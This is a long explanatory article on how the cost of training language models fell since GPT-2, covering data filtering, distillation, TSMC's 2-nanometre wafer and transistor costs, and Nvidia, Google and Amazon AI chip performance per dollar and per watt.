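| Fewer operations (learning algorithms and data) | 5× × 8× = 40× | 22× to 44× |
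| Fuller use of the hardware | 2.5× | 4.2× to 2.1× |
| Total | 600× | 589× |

More passes would increase the saving from fewer operations and reduce the saving from using the chips more fully, but their product would stay at about 94×. Running OpenAI's 2019 methods on rented H100s would have cut the bill from $43,000 to about $6,800. Running nanochat's methods on 2019 hardware at 2019 prices would have cut it to about $460, assuming the program could use the older chips equally well.

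Over seven years, the hardware gain averages 1.3× a year and the combined gain from everything else averages 1.9×. The number of operations alone fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, well below the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models up to 2023. One would expect a lower rate if some improvements help mainly in large training runs.

### How better data saves compute

A training step costs the same whether the text is spam or a chemistry lesson. If developers remove text that a model learns little from, the model can reach the same test score in fewer steps.

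OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Karpathy trained his January model on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To build it, researchers had a large language model rate a sample of pages for educational value. They then trained a small program to predict those ratings and used it to filter the rest. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* estimates that this filtering gives the same result with about 8× less text.

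Developers can also use a language model to produce new text, called synthetic data, for example by having it rewrite web pages more clearly. The same article cites the BeyondWeb project, which reported 7.7× faster training from systematic rewriting.

Distillation uses a larger model more directly. In its classic form, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible next word. These probabilities carry more information than the correct word alone, because they also show which other words would have been reasonable. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and 3 percent of the teacher's training compute, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. But someone had to train the teacher first, so training both models took 103 percent of the teacher's compute.

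In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that improvements like these account for a large part of algorithmic progress. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, which performs far better than Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, despite having nearly the same design and training method. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to a larger training set that is much closer to the tasks in the benchmarks. Llama 2 might still do better on obscure material that the benchmarks don't cover, such as forum posts from 2008.

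Millidge offered this as a judgement from experience and proposed an experiment to check it: train old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran a similar experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. At 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with a 2025 collection reduced the compute needed by 12×, and replacing the GPT-2 recipe with a 2025 one reduced it by 3.7×. These figures are not far from Byrnes's 8× and 5×. However, using the new recipe and new text together saved only about 15×, less than the 44× found by multiplying the two savings. The experiment also gave the GPT-2 recipe the best balance of model size and text for each compute budget, an advantage the original GPT-2 probably lacked.

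Gundlach thinks much of the apparent gain from better text comes from having more text and using it well. OpenAI had a small collection and went through it many times, whereas later developers had enough text to use each page once. Gundlach guesses that, with the amount of text held fixed, better quality saved 2× to 4×.

Switching to ClimbMix, a dataset from Nvidia, accounted for most of the fall in nanochat's training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours in March. But Karpathy had already tried three other well-known datasets in place of FineWeb-Edu, and none helped. Data probably accounts for more of the saving than learning algorithms do, but the evidence is too weak to confirm the 8× figure.

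### What the $73 leaves out

The $73 covers one successful training run. It excludes testing the model, collecting and filtering the text, and the compute for the large model that rated the pages. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* argues that open projects should use about four fifths of their compute to prepare data. Many developers can reuse a good collection for years, so only a small share of its cost belongs to any one run.

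The cost of failed experiments is harder to spread over many users. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks looking for improvements in a related contest. They made about 10,000 training runs, used 14,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time, and reduced the number of training steps by 2 percent, from 2,990 to 2,930. At $3 per chip-hour, the search would have cost $42,000, about as much as OpenAI's GPT-2 run.

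OpenAI's $43,000 figure also leaves out failed experiments and salaries, as does the widely quoted training cost of V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The 600× difference is therefore a fair comparison of two final runs, but developing GPT-2 and nanochat cost more than the $43,000 and $73 spent on those runs.

### From GPT-2 to larger models

Some of the savings on GPT-2 can't be repeated. Nanochat already uses about half of its chips' 16-bit computing capacity, so using the rest could at most double its speed. It also runs on a single machine, while the largest models need many thousands of chips that exchange data constantly.

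Patel and Han suspect that filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text. Large models have more room for it, and they need so much text that strict filtering would force developers to repeat the same pages dozens of times. By contrast, many improvements in model design since 2019 have kept large training runs from breaking down or running out of memory, so they save little when training a model the size of GPT-2.

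Methods developed on small models sometimes work on large ones. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Muon came from the contest to train the smaller version of GPT-2, and developers later used it for the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. It is less clear that other methods will carry over. In October 2026, Herman Brunborg cut the contest record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by giving the model hints from retrieved n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens (*N-gram hinted language modeling*). This sixfold gain was on one small model with one fixed target, so it is weak evidence about the cost of training a large model.

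Epoch AI compared GPT-3 with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b. Each model took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, roughly 7,000 times as much as nanochat, but gpt-oss-20b scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI used the relationship between MMLU scores and pretraining compute in OpenAI's earlier models to estimate how much more compute one of them would have needed to match that score. This gave a reduction in compute of 2× to 5× a year, or about 30× to 3,000× over the five years between the two models.

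This range could be too low. The earlier models came out in different years, so the later ones had better methods as well as more compute, but the calculation attributes all of their improvement to compute. The range could also be too high as a measure of general ability if OpenAI chose training data that resembles the test.

Gpt-oss-20b also benefited from post-training, which GPT-3 never had. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, according to a September 2025 Epoch AI article on why OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Because gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model, it uses extra compute on every question, which shifts some of the cost OpenAI saved in training to users.

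## TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers and the cost of a transistor

Cheaper hardware accounted for only about 6× of the 600× fall in the cost of training GPT-2. In earlier decades, much of such a fall would have come from hardware, because each new generation of chips had cheaper transistors. Transistor costs have now stopped falling, or nearly stopped, and TSMC's newest chips are the clearest example. TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) owns roughly 90 percent of the world's capacity for making the most advanced chips. It began volume production of its 2-nanometre generation, N2, at the end of 2025. Based on the most widely reported prices, a transistor on N2 costs 22 to 30 percent more than one on the previous 3-nanometre generation.

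Engineers call each generation of chip manufacturing a node. The names no longer refer to physical measurements. On TSMC's 5-nanometre node, N5, for example, the gates of neighbouring transistors are 51 nanometres apart.

### Power, density and cost

Until the mid-2000s, each new node let chipmakers fit more transistors into each square millimetre, at a lower cost per transistor, without increasing the heat given off per square millimetre.

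The heat benefit failed first. It rested on a rule now known as Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard, who set it out with colleagues in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches. Suppose every length shrinks by a factor of k and the voltage falls by k as well. C then falls by k and V² by k², while f can rise by k, so the power per transistor falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the power per square millimetre stays the same.

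Around 2005, engineers could no longer lower voltage in step with transistor size. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, but some current leaks through even when it is off. This leakage grows about tenfold each time engineers lower the threshold by a tenth of a volt or less. If they lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor becomes slow. With voltage and switching speed both fixed, shrinking a transistor's dimensions by a factor of k cuts its power only by k, so a chip packed k² times more densely runs hotter. Clock speeds therefore stalled at a few billion cycles a second, and designers began leaving parts of a chip idle to keep it cool.

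Density has kept improving, but more slowly. By TSMC's figures, the 7-nanometre node fitted 3 times as much logic (the circuits that calculate) into an area as the 16-nanometre node. N3E, the main early version of the 3-nanometre node, fits about 1.6 times as much as N5, and N2P, a refined N2, only 1.2 times as much as N3E. Real chips also contain memory and analog circuits. For a mix of half logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analog, N2 is 1.15 times as dense as N3E, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC begins quietly volume production of 2nm-class chips*. At the pace of Moore's law, density would have about doubled in the roughly two years between them.

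Heat is, oddly, less of a problem at the newest node. TSMC's figures for the 7-nanometre node, 55 percent less power at the same speed and 3 times the density, imply 35 percent more power per square millimetre. For N2P, 36 percent less power and 1.2 times the density imply 23 percent less power per square millimetre. If density had doubled, that figure would have risen by 28 percent.

Memory is limiting gains in transistor density. Chips keep the data they are working on in SRAM, a fast memory that usually takes six transistors per bit. An SRAM cell covers 0.021 square micrometres on both N5 and N3E. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) describes a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. Moving it from N5 to a 3-nanometre node shrinks the chip from 56 to 44 square millimetres, but the SRAM still takes up 12.6 square millimetres, so its share of the area rises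 from 22.5 to nearly 30 percent. Layout techniques that pack logic more tightly don't help SRAM, according to TechInsights' *TSMC Reveals 3nm Process Details*. SRAM shrank somewhat again on N2. TSMC's *Logic* gives about 38 megabits per square millimetre, compared with WikiChip Fuse's estimate of roughly 32 for N3E, though the two figures may not include the surrounding circuits in the same way.

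### Why wafers became expensive

Factories make chips on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres across, and chip designers such as Nvidia pay TSMC by the wafer. TSMC does not publish its prices, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists reported prices of $3,000 for the 28-nanometre node, $10,000 for 7 nanometres, $16,000 for 5 nanometres, $18,000 to $20,000 for 3 nanometres and $30,000 for 2 nanometres.

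Lithography, the printing of circuit patterns with light, accounts for part of the rise. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and when the lines are too fine for one exposure, the factory must split the pattern over two or more. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) puts the first version of the 3-nanometre node at about 25 EUV layers, almost double the number for N5. That version was expensive, and many of its chips were faulty. TSMC responded with N3E, which has 19 EUV layers and replaces double exposures with single ones, but packs transistors less densely.

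New kinds of transistor also need new machines. Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, estimates that a factory able to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion for N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion for N2. Such a factory makes 3 million wafers in five years at full capacity, so the building and equipment come to about $5,300 per wafer for N5 and over $9,300 for N2. This difference accounts for a large part of the increase in the cost of a wafer, but far from all of it.

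### Working out the cost of a transistor

Some chips on every wafer don't work, and the working ones have to pay for the rest:

cost per good transistor = wafer price ÷ (transistors per wafer × yield)

Nvidia's B200, which TSMC makes on a version of its 5-nanometre technology, contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), each with an area of about 800 square millimetres and 104 billion transistors. Around 64 such dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer costs $17,000 and that about 60 percent of the dies work (the yield), which gives 38 good dies at roughly $440 each, or $4.30 per billion transistors.

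The usual calculation for N2 uses prices of $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one, a 1.5-fold increase. If density rises by 15 to 23 percent and yield is equal, the cost per transistor rises by 22 to 30 percent (1.5 ÷ 1.23 = 1.22 and 1.5 ÷ 1.15 = 1.30).

The density figures are fairly reliable. Live in the Future's *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Cost $30,000 Each*, an unsigned compilation of press and analyst estimates, reports a 23 percent gain in density, slightly above the 20 percent that TSMC gives for pure logic. With TSMC's own range of 15 to 20 percent, the cost per transistor rises by 25 to 30 percent.

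The wafer prices are much less certain, especially the 3-nanometre price. Epoch AI uses $20,000, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, calls $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer a 66 percent increase, which implies about $18,000 for a 3-nanometre one. But TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites supply-chain sources who put 3-nanometre wafers at $25,000 to $27,000.

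| Price of a 3 nm wafer | Rise to $30,000 | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|
| $18,000 | 67% | up 39% to 45% |
| $20,000 | 50% | up 25% to 30% |
| $25,000 | 20% | unchanged to up 4% |
| $27,000 | 11% | down 3% to 7% |

The $30,000 price for an N2 wafer is also in doubt. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, writes for TechInsights, which takes chips apart and models their cost. From TSMC's accounts, the firm estimated that large customers paid thousands of dollars less than $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer once production was under way. Jones expected N2 to average less than $30,000, partly because a price that high would push customers towards Intel and Samsung. Large buyers also pay less than small ones, so no single price applies to all customers.

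Some of the disagreement may arise because the prices were quoted at different times. TSMC now raises its prices every year, including on older nodes, and *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reports plans for another increase of 5 to 10 percent on advanced nodes in 2027. If 3-nanometre wafers did go from under $20,000 to $25,000, N2 looks cheap by comparison mainly because the older transistors became more expensive. At any of these prices, N2 falls far short of the 30 percent cut in cost per transistor that a new node used to bring.

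The comparison also assumes equal yield, which is rarely the case early in production. If the yield of a large chip rises from 50 to 70 percent as the factory gains experience, each good transistor becomes 29 percent cheaper, which more than cancels an increase of 22 to 30 percent. A fair comparison would be between mature N2 and mature N3E, but N2 has been in volume production for only about a year.

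The next node, A16, looks more expensive per transistor. It delivers power through the back of the wafer, which requires bonding the finished wafer face-down to another, grinding it to a few micrometres thick and building the power lines on the exposed side. If a wafer costs the rumoured $45,000 and density rises by TSMC's figure of 7 to 10 percent, transistors would cost 36 to 40 percent more than on N2. For a large AI chip, Bajarin's modelling puts the cost of a billion transistors at about $5.40 on N5 and $11 on A16, though Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than in the exact figures.

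### When transistors stopped getting cheaper

Some engineers think cost per transistor stopped falling long before N2. Zvi Or-Bach, whose company develops a rival approach based on stacking circuits, argued in 2014 that it had stopped at the 28-nanometre node. Milind Shah of Google presented the same conclusion at a chip conference in 2023. In his data, the cost of 100 million logic gates has been flat or rising since 2012.

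In Live in the Future's figures, by contrast, the cost per billion transistors falls from $2.77 at 28 nanometres to $0.97 at 3 nanometres, then rises at N2. These figures are based on the highest density each node allows and ignore faulty chips. The N5 figure is $1.32, about a third of the $4.30 for the B200. The B200's lower density, its yield, and the silicon wasted at the wafer's round edge explain almost all of the difference.

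Advertised densities can also make transistors look cheaper than they are. TSMC announced 1.84 times the logic density for N5, but Patel and Ahmad cite a measured gain of about 52 percent. With wafer prices rising from $10,000 to $16,000, a transistor would be 13 percent cheaper than on the 7-nanometre node at the advertised density, but 5 percent more expensive at the measured one. For N3E, Patel and Ahmad found about 15 percent cheaper transistors in the best case and no change for a typical chip. This fits Bajarin's view that costs had been roughly flat for years before they began to rise. The old rate of decline did end around 28 nanometres, though the claim that nothing improved after that is probably a little too strong.

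Inflation makes the recent rise look somewhat steeper than it is. Hutcheson notes in *Moore's Law broken?* that inflation of 4 percent a year adds up to 8 percent over two years, so transistors on a node with only 7 percent more density would cost more even if nothing else changed.

A better objection is that customers want calculations, which cost less when transistors use less electricity. Suppose the logic in an AI chip draws 700 watts continuously for four years. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs nearly $2,000, so N2's 30 percent saving would be worth about $590. If the logic would otherwise cost $900, a 30 percent price increase would add $270. On these assumptions, the electricity savings exceed the extra cost of the transistors. A phone would save far less because it sits idle most of the day.

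### What goes into the price of an AI chip

For AI, the cost of logic matters less than the argument over it suggests, because logic is a small part of what buyers pay for. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the manufacturing cost. At $35,000, the middle of the reported range of $30,000 to $40,000, the price divides like this:

| Part of the B200 | Amount | Share of manufacturing cost | Share of price |
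|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 | 45% | 8% |
| Packaging | $1,100 | 17% | 3% |
| Parts lost in faulty packaging | $1,000 | 16% | 3% |
| Logic dies | $900 | 14% | 3% |
| Other components | about $500 | 8% | 1% |
| Nvidia's gross margin | $28,600 | – | 82% |

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the logic and feed it data. Packaging joins the logic and memory into one unit. If packaging fails, Nvidia loses both.

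If its logic cost 30 percent more, the B200 would cost about $270 more to make. That is 4 percent of the manufacturing cost and less than 1 percent of the price. Even if the logic cost twice as much, the price would rise by under 3 percent if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost.

Some of these estimates are loose. Epoch AI, for example, puts packaging losses between $420 and $1,700. The 82 percent also has to cover research, software and staff, so it is not profit. Nvidia sells most of these chips inside servers and racks, where margins are probably lower, and its company-wide margin has been about 73 percent. Even so, logic is a small item.

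Other AI chips are similar to the B200. Epoch AI estimates that, across the AI chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, logic stayed at 13 to 14 percent of spending on components from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52 to 63 percent. The memory is made by stacking chips, and each added layer is another chance for a fault, so the yield of a finished stack can be much lower than that of the separate chips. Memory and packaging, both in short supply in 2026, therefore affect the cost of making an AI chip more than the price of a 2-nanometre wafer does.

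Flat transistor costs still change how companies build AI chips. A designer could once double the number of transistors at each new node and pay about the same for the silicon. Nvidia got most of the B200's extra transistors by using two very large dies where its predecessor, the H100, had one, so it pays for about twice as much silicon. It can afford the extra silicon because logic accounts for only 3 percent of the chip's price.

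## Nvidia's AI chips from P100 to Blackwell

Calculations on AI chips have become far cheaper, even though transistor prices have barely fallen in recent years. Nvidia released the P100, an early chip for AI data centres, in 2016. The GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, according to Epoch AI. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing speed, an average gain of 49 percent a year over nine years.

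After the P100, Nvidia's main AI chips were the V100 (2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2022) and the B200 (2024). The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation, as does the H200, a version with more memory. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, and the B300 to its revision, Blackwell Ultra. In the GB200 and GB300, Nvidia pairs these chips with its own general-purpose processors and usually links 72 of them in one rack. The Vera Rubin generation followed in 2026.

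### Compute per dollar since 2023

Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year since 2023 comes from a separate calculation, based on the chips that companies bought in each quarter. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 percent. The formula is

performance per dollar = total performance of all chips sold ÷ total spent on them

This gives the same result as averaging the chips' performance per dollar, with each chip weighted by its share of spending. For the last quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's figures work out like this:

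| Chip | Spending, $ billion | Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | Spending × performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 32.03 | 2.33 | 74.6 |
| GB200 | 15.51 | 1.76 | 27.3 |
| Google TPU v6e | 1.63 | 5.88 | 9.6 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 1.34 | 4.38 | 5.9 |
| H100 and H200 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| All others | 9.00 | 2.42 | 21.8 |
| Total | 60.12 | | 139.8 |

Dividing 139.8 by 60.12 gives 2.3, so the average dollar bought 2.3 times as much computing speed as a dollar spent on an H100. The same calculation for the first quarter of 2023 gives 0.92. Growth between these two quarters averages 40 percent a year. This is lower than Epoch AI's 49 percent, which comes from a trend line through all twelve quarters, because the first quarter was better than the next three.

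Growth was uneven. Until mid-2024, average performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year, because most spending went to H100s, whose price fell slowly. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell. By the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300 accounted for 79 percent of spending. Because the switch was nearly complete, the average rose by less than 3 percent in the final quarter. A growth rate measured over a few years therefore depends heavily on how many times buyers moved to a new generation of chips in that period.

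Trade rules also had a small effect on the average. To comply with US export controls, Nvidia sold a slowed-down chip in China, the H20, which offered less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. In early 2025 the H20 accounted for about a tenth of all spending. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. The H20 had disappeared from the sales figures by the end of the year, which raised the average without any improvement in technology.

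### What the measure counts and what it misses

Epoch AI's unit, bit-operations per second, is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores roughly 15,800 trillion with either 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, because it runs twice as fast with 8-bit ones. By this measure, doubling a chip's speed by halving the length of the numbers is no improvement, though a developer who can use the shorter numbers gets twice as much done.

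The GB300 is an exception. Its 4-bit arithmetic is 50% faster than the GB200's, but its 8-bit arithmetic is no faster. If Epoch AI had rated it on 8-bit numbers, the GB300 would score about 1.55 instead of 2.33, and the average for the last quarter of 2025 would be 1.9 instead of 2.3. Some of the recent growth therefore benefits only developers who can use 4-bit numbers.

Peak speed also doesn't measure memory, the links between chips or the quality of the software. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year*, Li reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6× in a year on an index that includes memory and links, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6×. The prices cover chips rather than whole servers, and Epoch AI uses one typical price for each chip, though large customers may pay less.

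Older estimates gave slower growth. An earlier Epoch AI study covered 470 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip from which Nvidia's AI chips descend, released between 2006 and 2021. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, or grew 33 percent a year. The study measured 32-bit arithmetic, but designers were putting much of their effort into arithmetic with shorter numbers. Bergal's 2019 estimates, which the study quotes, showed faster growth with shorter numbers. Performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years with 32-bit numbers, every 3 years with 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years with 16-bit numbers and an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step.

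Epoch AI doubted the last of these figures because it rested on nine data points. In its own data, 16-bit performance per dollar improved only slightly faster than 32-bit. The choice of chips probably explains part of the difference between the old and new series, because the old one gave a little-used gaming card as much weight as a best-selling AI chip. For the 26 processors in the study that AI researchers had used, growth was 40 percent a year.

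### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reports in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) that a single chip's peak speed for inference rose from 4 trillion operations per second on the 2012 K20X to 4,000 trillion on the H100. The press has named this pace "Huang's law", after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, at 20,000 trillion.

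| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more at once | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Twice the silicon | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Nvidia's gain is far above the 32× that Moore's law gives in a decade, but it is measured using the fastest type of arithmetic on each chip, with 32-bit numbers on the K20X and 8-bit numbers on the H100. Without shorter numbers and skipped zeros, the gain is 12.5 × 2.5, or 31×, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law. Most of that 31× still came from design. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, Nvidia's own account of Dally's talk, attributes only 2.5× to the move from the 28-nanometre to the 5-nanometre node.

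A new node helps mainly by reducing the energy each operation takes. If it cuts that energy by 30 percent, a chip can do about 1.4 times as many operations with the same power (1 ÷ 0.7).

A simpler way to make a chip faster is to use more silicon. The B200 has two dies, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 10-terabyte-per-second connection lets programs use them as one chip. Two dies do twice the work of one, but they also use more power.

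The instructions in the table are mostly for matrix units, circuits that multiply whole grids of numbers at once. Language models spend most of their compute on such multiplications. According to Dally, fetching and preparing an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes 1.5. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids requires 64 of these multiply-and-add steps. Using one instruction per step would take 64 × 31.5, or about 2,000 picojoules. Using a single instruction for the whole grid would take 30 + 64 × 1.5, or 126 picojoules, about a sixteenth as much.

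Multiplying shorter numbers takes less energy because a multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Two 32-bit numbers have 1,024 such pairs, and two 8-bit numbers have 64. Dally's energy figures for multiplying whole numbers have nearly the same ratio, at 3.1 picojoules for 32-bit numbers and 0.2 for 8-bit ones. The drawback is rounding error, which engineers can reduce by choosing carefully which values the format can represent. In Dally's example, errors reach 33 percent with evenly spaced 4-bit values and 9 percent with logarithmically spaced ones.

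Skipping zeros speeds up only specially prepared models. The developer sets two of every four parameters to zero, and the chip leaves out those multiplications, which doubles its peak speed.

### Memory and links between chips

Dally's table leaves out memory and links, which often limit how fast a model can answer. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. An H100 that reads 3.4 terabytes per second can go through them 49 times a second, so one user gets at most 49 tokens per second. At the B200's 8 terabytes per second, the limit is 114. Providers group requests together so that each reading of the parameters serves many users.

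The amount of memory also matters, because the chip stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested servers on recorded sessions of AI agents writing software. The B300 has 50 percent more memory than the B200, but it could store results for nearly twice as many tokens, 43 million instead of 22 million. The model takes up a fixed amount of memory, so most of the extra was free for conversations. Even so, the two chips had similar performance per dollar, with the B300 ahead mainly under heavy load.

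Links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. A B200 server connects eight chips with fast links, and a GB200 rack connects 72. The chips are of the same generation, so comparing the two systems roughly shows what the links contribute. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that when every user received 60 tokens per second, each chip in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as each chip in the server. At 130 tokens per second, the advantage nearly disappeared and the rack cost more per token, because so few users can share a system at that speed that eight chips are enough.

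### Which gains can continue

Several of these gains can't happen again on the same scale. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and a 2-bit number would have only four. Matrix units have already cut the energy spent on instructions to about a fifth of the total, so eliminating the rest would yield little further gain. Skipping half of the parameters gave a one-time twofold gain, though chips might one day skip more.

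Dally is more optimistic and expects another tenfold gain in efficiency from using better number formats, skipping more zeros and moving less data. Nvidia has built an experimental circuit on a 5-nanometre node that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt. The B200 does about 20 trillion on a similar basis. The circuit covers only 0.15 square millimetres, though, and a full-size chip also has to power its memory and links.

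Chipmakers can keep adding silicon, faster memory and larger groups of linked chips, but they pay for these each time.

### Performance per watt

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 reached 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, and Meta's MTIA chip reached 2.1 trillion.

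Blackwell fell somewhat short of this trend. The A100 does about 0.8 trillion operations per second per watt, and Epoch AI estimates that the B200 is roughly three times as efficient, at 2.3 trillion. The B200 is 1.7 times as efficient as the H100, which came out two years earlier, an increase of 29 percent a year.

Dally gives a much larger gain, 1,250× in 12 years, or 81 percent a year. Most of the difference comes from number formats. If shorter numbers and skipped zeros raised efficiency as much as they raised speed, they account for 64× of the gain. The remaining 20× works out to 28 percent a year, close to the figure for Blackwell.

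Over the longer term, AI chips' performance per dollar and performance per watt have improved at similar rates, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about as much power demand as before.

### Nvidia's claims and independent tests

When Nvidia announced Blackwell in 2024, it promised up to 30 times Hopper's inference performance and 25 times its energy efficiency. These figures looked implausible given that Blackwell performs only 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per watt as Hopper.

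The best independent check is InferenceX, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm runs public models on real hardware and publishes the code and logs for each test, according to its *About InferenceX*. Tests in February 2026 supported the 30× claim. Patel and colleagues found that GB200 racks produced up to 55 times as many tokens as H100s when each user received 75 tokens per second. The GB300 produced up to 65 times as many as the H100 when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as many when only the GB300 used 4-bit numbers.

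These are best cases. A system can produce more tokens in total when it serves many users slowly than when it serves each user quickly. Near its highest speed per user, an older chip can serve very few users, so the newer chip's advantage is very large there and smaller at lower speeds. Nvidia also supplied hardware for the tests, and its engineers helped tune the systems.

Tests on agents gave more modest results. Quilici and colleagues found that the B300 delivered 12 times the H100's performance per dollar on the Chinese model Qwen3.5. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, also a Chinese model, the older H200 was competitive with the B200 per dollar when few agents ran at once. Estimates of energy efficiency also vary. In a text that IT-Online reprinted, Nvidia used InferenceX data to claim that the GB300 produces up to 50 times Hopper's output per megawatt. Another firm, Artificial Analysis, measured up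 to 20 times the H200's output per megawatt, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA GB300 Shows 20x Agentic AI Performance Gain Over Hopper*.

The published gains for Vera Rubin vary even more:

| Compared with | Task | Gain | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | Agents writing software | up to 30× per megawatt | Nvidia's own test, August 2026 |
| Previous generation | Agents | over 10× per watt | MLPerf, November 2026 |
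| Blackwell Ultra | Training | up to 2× in speed | MLPerf, November 2026 |

The first result comes from *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) and the second from *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). MLPerf is an industry benchmark in which companies run set tasks under common rules, so its figures are more trustworthy than those from Nvidia's own test. The training result, from NVIDIA (2026), compares speed, not power, so the gain per watt could be smaller than 2×. Training keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, while agents depend more on memory and the links between chips, which probably explains much of the gap between 2× and 10×.

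Software accounts for some of the gains too. On one set of tests, the B200's output doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, with no change to the chip. Dally reported that better software had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast at training. Multiplying a measured hardware gain by a separate gain in algorithms therefore risks counting these software improvements twice.

### Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium

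Large cloud companies also design their own AI chips. Google uses its tensor processing units, or TPUs, to train its Gemini models, and Anthropic runs Claude on over a million of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*. Both chips are built around large grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, which reduces how often they need to access memory. Google's first TPU had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor on neural networks and 80 times its energy efficiency. Ordinary processors were by then improving very slowly, with annual growth in their speed on a single task falling from 52 percent in the 1980s to 3 percent by 2018.

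In Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e has 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 has 1.9 times. The two chips accounted for 5 percent of that quarter's spending and 11 percent of the computing speed. But Epoch AI counts what Google and Amazon pay to have their chips made, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin. Priced at its manufacturing cost, a B200 would have about 5.5 times the performance per dollar, and Blackwell would beat both custom chips. Much of the custom chips' apparent advantage therefore comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin.

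Google now sells TPUs to other companies, which allows a fairer comparison. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's newer TPUv7 delivered up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5. All the chips used 8-bit numbers, so the test left out Blackwell's faster 4-bit arithmetic. The test also used single questions instead of long agent sessions.

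TPUs are becoming a larger part of the market. Shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If more buyers choose cheaper custom chips, or Nvidia lowers its prices to keep them, average performance per dollar will rise even if the chips improve no faster.

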